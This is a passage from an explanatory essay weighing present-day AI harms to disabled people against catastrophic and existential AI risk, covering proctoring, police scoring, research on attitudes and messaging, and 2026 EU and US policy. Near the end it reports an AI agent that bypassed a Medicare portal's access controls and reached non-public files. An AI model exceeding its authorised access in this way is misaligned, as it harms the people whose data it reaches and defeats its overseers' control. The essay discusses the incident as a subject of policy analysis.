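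One consideration is whether somebody has to make the decision anyway, as when a judge must decide whether to release a defendant or an employer must choose among applicants. In these cases, a tool should be compared with the person who would otherwise decide, who may be worse. Bergan's proctor and the Chicago commander were both people, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that adding a human reviewer does not remove bias. Their colleague Shetty replied on the podcast that an algorithm applies its designers' standards at scale, so oversight has to begin before anyone buys it. Still, an audited score could sometimes treat a disabled defendant better than an unaided judge would.

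Chicago's list is different because it gave police a new reason to watch people. Police already had to decide whom to investigate after a shooting, but they didn't have to score nearly 400,000 residents in advance. A tool like this should therefore have to produce better results than leaving people alone.

It also matters whether people can opt out or get an alternative. An exam board can offer a human proctor or a different kind of test, and a student who was treated unfairly can sometimes retake the exam. Chicago residents could not opt out of being scored, and an arrest can follow someone for years, as it did Mikhail Arroyo. Brown's rule for hiring tools is that a tool should be dropped if no accommodation or alternative is possible. Chicago's list should be dropped under the same rule, and one can reach this conclusion without wanting to abolish the police.

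School monitoring is closer to policing than the report's recommendations suggest. In another CDT survey, 71% of teachers said their school monitored school-issued devices, but only 16% said it monitored family-owned ones. Opting out is therefore easiest for families who can buy their own laptop. An audit offers little protection where schools share what they find with the police.

By these tests, CDT had its priorities backward when it supported a ban on automated proctoring but only a moratorium on police face recognition. A school can correct a proctoring mistake more easily than a court can make up for a night in jail. The best defense of CDT's position is that schools can easily do without proctoring software because they have other ways to give exams, while face recognition may help solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. This is a reasonable argument for a moratorium, but it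 does not address Brown's worry about protesters.

### Access through AI

A general suspicion of AI would also hurt disabled people who depend on it. Shawn Murinko, a civil rights attorney with cerebral palsy, struggled in law school to lift casebooks and turn their pages. His professors let him use online databases instead. In *How AI Gave Me Access*, Murinko (2026) writes that AI now helps him read and synthesize complex material, and calls it "a lifeline". He takes fears about jobs and human agency seriously, but wants policymakers to fund accessible technology as well as regulate it.

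Murinko's account is evidence against any argument that treats AI mainly as a danger to disabled people, though one man's account is not enough to establish how many people benefit. He chooses when to use his tools and can ignore a bad answer, whereas Bergan had to accept the proctor to take the test.

*The Intersection of Technology, Disability Rights and Worker Rights*, a broader 2024 study by the National Disability Institute and New Disabled South, found both benefits and harms at work. It drew on 30 interviews, nine focus groups and a national survey, and concentrated on workers in manufacturing, warehouses, retail and delivery. Brown has worked for the institute, but the study is credited to the two organizations, so its conclusions are not necessarily Brown's.

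The researchers concluded that AI tools designed together with disabled people can help them become more independent at work. They also found that surveillance pushes people to work faster, which raises the risk of injury and sometimes of long-term disability. In their view, the harm comes from how people with power choose to use technology, which is itself neither harmful nor beneficial. That view fits a speech-recognition program better than software built to flag unusual eye movements.

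Access tools can also become compulsory. Wang and colleagues found that some institutions rushed to adopt assistive technology to meet their obligations cheaply, and undermined support that already worked. Some blind users also had no way to check whether an AI system's output was correct. Murinko's professors gave him the databases because he could not use the books. A university could also claim to be providing access if it replaced a student's human reader with a chatbot to save money, even if the student wanted the reader back.

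## Present-day harms and catastrophic risks: which should come first

Home-care formulas, exam proctoring and police scores cause present-day harms, meaning injuries and losses from systems already in use. Many AI researchers worry more about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes very large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. The extreme case is existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In May 2023, more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. People who work on discrimination objected, and the two groups have argued since about what governments and funders should deal with first.

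Brown has no known position in this dispute. They don't mention extinction or loss of control in the CSIS podcast or the Social Science Research Council interview. Both date from 2022, and the dispute became prominent only after ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. Any ranking of the two concerns drawn from Brown's work is an inference that Brown might reject.

Brown's best-known phrase, about the communities with the most to lose, leans toward putting present-day harms first. On the CSIS podcast, they explained that these communities are the ones that "already have been, and will continue to be, the most impacted" by discrimination. A community therefore qualifies because it has already been hurt. Without that definition, the phrase would apply equally well to extinction, since everyone alive would lose everything.

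### What researchers have documented

The simplest reason to start with present-day harms is that they are already documented. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily M. Bender argue this in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a 2024 opinion piece for *Scientific American*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They want policy to rest on research into such harms, and call the idea of all-powerful machines going rogue a "fantasy". The editors of *Nature* took a similar position in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article disputing their editorial, quotes their call for serious discussion of "actual risks".

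The 2024 version of a review by Wang and colleagues covers 75 papers from 2019 to 2023. They identified 175 instances of harm to disabled people and grouped these into 48 themes. Loss of services or benefits was the largest category, with 22 instances.

Wang and colleagues reached the figure of 175 by counting comments and testimony, from disabled participants or researchers, that linked an algorithmic system to disabled people's well-being. The figure can't be turned into a rate, because the review doesn't give the number of people harmed or the number exposed. A cut that affected thousands of people could count once, the same as one person's complaint about a chatbot. When a chatbot described disability in stereotypes, they recorded two instances, because the descriptions also left out people whose disabilities aren't physical. They excluded 160 papers that didn't focus on the harms of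 algorithms, so nobody can use the total to weigh harms against benefits either.

The inventory also mixes harms that occurred with harms that researchers only anticipated. This is sensible, but it weakens the contrast between documented and speculative harms. In their California proposal on hiring tests, Brown, too, asked for action on predicted harm.

Documentation can't settle which risks should come first, because an extinction would leave nobody to document it. If governments counted only recorded harms, they would have to ignore the risk of extinction however likely it became. The records are still a good reason to act quickly on hiring and benefits, where people know what went wrong and often how to fix it.

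### Who bears the harm

Rua Williams, who studies technology at Purdue University and advised CDT's project on disability and AI, is more concerned with power. In a 2025 book, Williams argues that AI is sorting minds into worthy and unworthy, much as eugenics sorted lives. In *Disabling Intelligences*, a review of the book, Quinn (2026) mentions two of its examples: lending software that discriminates against Black mortgage applicants and insurers' systems that harm disabled people. On this view, present-day harms deserve priority because they fall mostly on people who are already marginalized.

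Oliver Haimson and three colleagues at the University of Michigan surveyed 742 US residents about AI. According to Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025), nonbinary, transgender and disabled people held significantly more negative views than other groups. Haimson told the University of Michigan School of Information that people who are wary of AI have often dealt with systems that misidentified, excluded or harmed them. This is a plausible explanation, but a survey of attitudes can't establish what caused them.

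OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, reports in its summary of the survey, *AI Attitudes Among Marginalized Populations in the U.S*, that people of color, and Black participants in particular, were more positive about AI. This is the opposite of the pattern for disability, and the group averages don't show what a Black disabled person is likely to think. General attitudes to AI also don't show whether people would rather have the government work on discrimination or on catastrophes. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, describe disabled people who use generative AI despite distrusting it.

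In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues ask who is warning about extinction. Prominent voices include technology executives, who have money at stake, and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The paper cites a description of the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a degree, living in North America or Europe. Estimates of the risk depend heavily on judgment, and a narrow group may share the same blind spots, though this doesn't make the warnings false. Brown's question about who leads the research is fair to ask here too.

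### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hanna and Bender also say that research from corporate labs misdirects regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Williams argues instead that AI itself distracts from injustice. One of Williams's examples is the "Disability Diversion", in which developers justify a product by saying it will help disabled people, without designing it around what disabled people want. Williams's criticism is close to Brown's criticism of technosolutionism, and it would apply even without any talk of extinction.

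Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

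The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

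This is good evidence that worrying about one kind of risk doesn't make readers worry less about the other. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because participants could give every risk a ten, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the same reservation and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the opposing view that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible.

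To prove distraction at that level, critics would have to show that talk of extinction changed what institutions did and that present-day harms got less attention as a result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into these steps. For instance, critics say that warnings of extinction drive up hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and fears of extinction came afterward.

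Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They conclude that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, but that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners against catastrophic risk therefore have a practical reason to talk about present-day harms. Brown might not welcome this, since a campaign could use a disabled person's story to pass a law that does nothing for disabled people.

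### The case for catastrophic risk

Extinction would kill some eight billion people, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it means eight million expected deaths, far more than any benefits formula could cause. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes such as extinction if AI reached human level. But nobody can check that estimate against past cases. If the real chance were one in a billion, there would be eight expected deaths.

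A catastrophe might also be impossible to reverse, as extinction would be, whereas courts were able to stop Arkansas from using its home-care algorithm. Smaller harms can be permanent too. Mikhail Arroyo eventually got his apartment, but he lost a year waiting for it.

The philosopher Toby Ord also counts the future generations who would never be born and could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Jecker and colleagues reply that people who never exist aren't wronged by not existing. Even if they are right, their reply doesn't apply to the eight billion people who do exist. Jecker and colleagues themselves want to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

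Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that no one has to choose between addressing present-day harms and catastrophic risks. They helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, and argue that both kinds of harm share causes. Developers can't reliably make AI systems do what they intend, and competition pushes organizations to deploy them too early, with little accountability. One of their examples is a health system's algorithm that used past spending as a proxy for medical need. Black patients got less care than they needed because less money had been spent on them. Brauner and Chan propose more democratic control over computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more funding for research on safety and social effects.

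The overlap is smaller than they suggest. A government monitoring large amounts of computing power would not detect Idaho's spreadsheet. A system that does exactly what officials intend can still hurt people, as Indiana's welfare automation suggests. An auditor who can tell whether a model might evade human control may know nothing about home care. The two concerns overlap most on accountability, because both require outsiders who can inspect a system and have it stopped.

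*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present-day harms from AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, people who distrust a government agency because of its benefits software might ignore the agency's warnings in a pandemic. This argument gives people who care only about extinction a reason to work on discrimination, but only on the kinds that affect human survival.

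### Disabled people in an emergency

Shew told a reporter that the greatest worry about language models was their use of water and power. The reporter, who is also disabled, had expected an answer about disability. Shew sees a connection, because climate change and scarcity will hurt disabled people first and on a greater scale, and emergency planners don't plan for their survival. Shew mentions Hurricane Katrina and the California wildfires. Much smaller failures can also be dangerous. At Thanksgiving in 2019, a software fault interrupted a popular glucose monitor, and the company took many hours to tell users, some of whom believed it was still working.

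Jecker and colleagues cite a standard formula in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Suppose an AI-assisted attack cuts off a region's electricity for a week. If the blackout kills one in 10,000 residents overall, but one in 500 of those who depend on ventilators, ventilator users face 20 times the overall risk. The hazard and exposure are the same, so the difference comes from vulnerability. In an extinction, everyone is totally vulnerable, so disabled people face no extra risk.

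Disability justice therefore gives a distinctive reason to prevent catastrophes that some people would survive, because in those somebody decides whom to rescue. Shew doesn't apply this point to AI catastrophes, but it readily applies to them. Disabled people have the same reason as everyone else to prevent extinction.

People who agree on preventing catastrophe could still disagree about how to do it. A government might try to catch would-be weapon makers by monitoring what people ask chatbots, and Brown has criticized similar monitoring of students. Jecker and colleagues report the worry that a focus on the far future can justify sacrificing the rights of people alive now. People could also disagree about what counts as losing "humanity's prospects". Shew expects the future to contain more disabled people, contrary to Silicon Valley's hopes. Someone who thinks a good future has no disability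 in it may be trying to protect what disability justice advocates would consider a loss.

### Two test cases from 2026

In July 2026 the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Duties for the uses listed in an annex to the AI Act were due to start in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. These uses include screening job applicants, monitoring workers, deciding who gets public benefits and watching for cheating in exams. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Existing discrimination and privacy laws still apply, but people assessed by AI in the listed uses must wait an extra 16 months for the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight.

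Talk of extinction probably did not cause this delay. The European Commission proposed it because technical standards were late and businesses wanted simpler rules, and the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, which is a present-day harm. The delay still looks like what Hanna and Bender feared, especially as the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones, have applied since August 2025. Brown would probably explain the delay by power, since companies that sell hiring software can lobby over a timetable more easily than the applicants their software rejects.

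The other case is harder to classify. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed the portal's access controls and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered a forensic investigation. OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) adds that three other government systems may have been compromised. Albanese called the direct effects minor,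 according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

The breach was a present-day incident and also a small failure of control, because the agent went where nobody had authorized it to go. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, but that comparison doesn't account for an agent that can get past a government's access controls. The incident shows that people who worry about losing control of AI have real events to study, though it is not evidence that AI could end humanity.

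The Medicare breach also supports Brauner and Chan better than Idaho's spreadsheet does. A duty to report breaches promptly would help both people whose information a government holds and researchers who want to know when agents exceed their instructions. Australians had no say in whether an AI company's agent could probe a public health system, and for months they couldn't even object. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays inside the Australian government, so a reporting rule that covered only companies would leave part of the problem unsolved.

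### US guidance on disability discrimination

American job applicants have less official help than they did when Brown was at CDT. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA in the workplace, issued guidance on AI and hiring, and Shetty welcomed it on the podcast. In *Centering Disability Rights in US Tech Policy 35 Years After ADA*, Maitreya Shah of the American Association of People with Disabilities told Aboulafia (2025) that the EEOC had tried to enforce the law on AI hiring tools "until the previous administration at least", and that many questions remained unanswered.

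The ADA still applies. In the collection *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows et al., 2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows writes that AI hiring tools must comply with existing federal and state law, and that wearable devices could violate the ADA if they collect information that reveals a worker's disability. In March 2026, the National Council on Disability (2026), a federal agency that advises Congress and the president, warned a Senate subcommittee that AI can develop biases about disabled people.

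Applicants can still sue, but Shetty pointed out that they rarely do because they seldom know what data a tool collected or how it judged them. An agency can demand that information without waiting for an applicant to work out what happened. Enforcing the ADA would take lawyers and investigators, few of whom would otherwise be testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, so the government could do it now without taking much from efforts to prevent a catastrophe.
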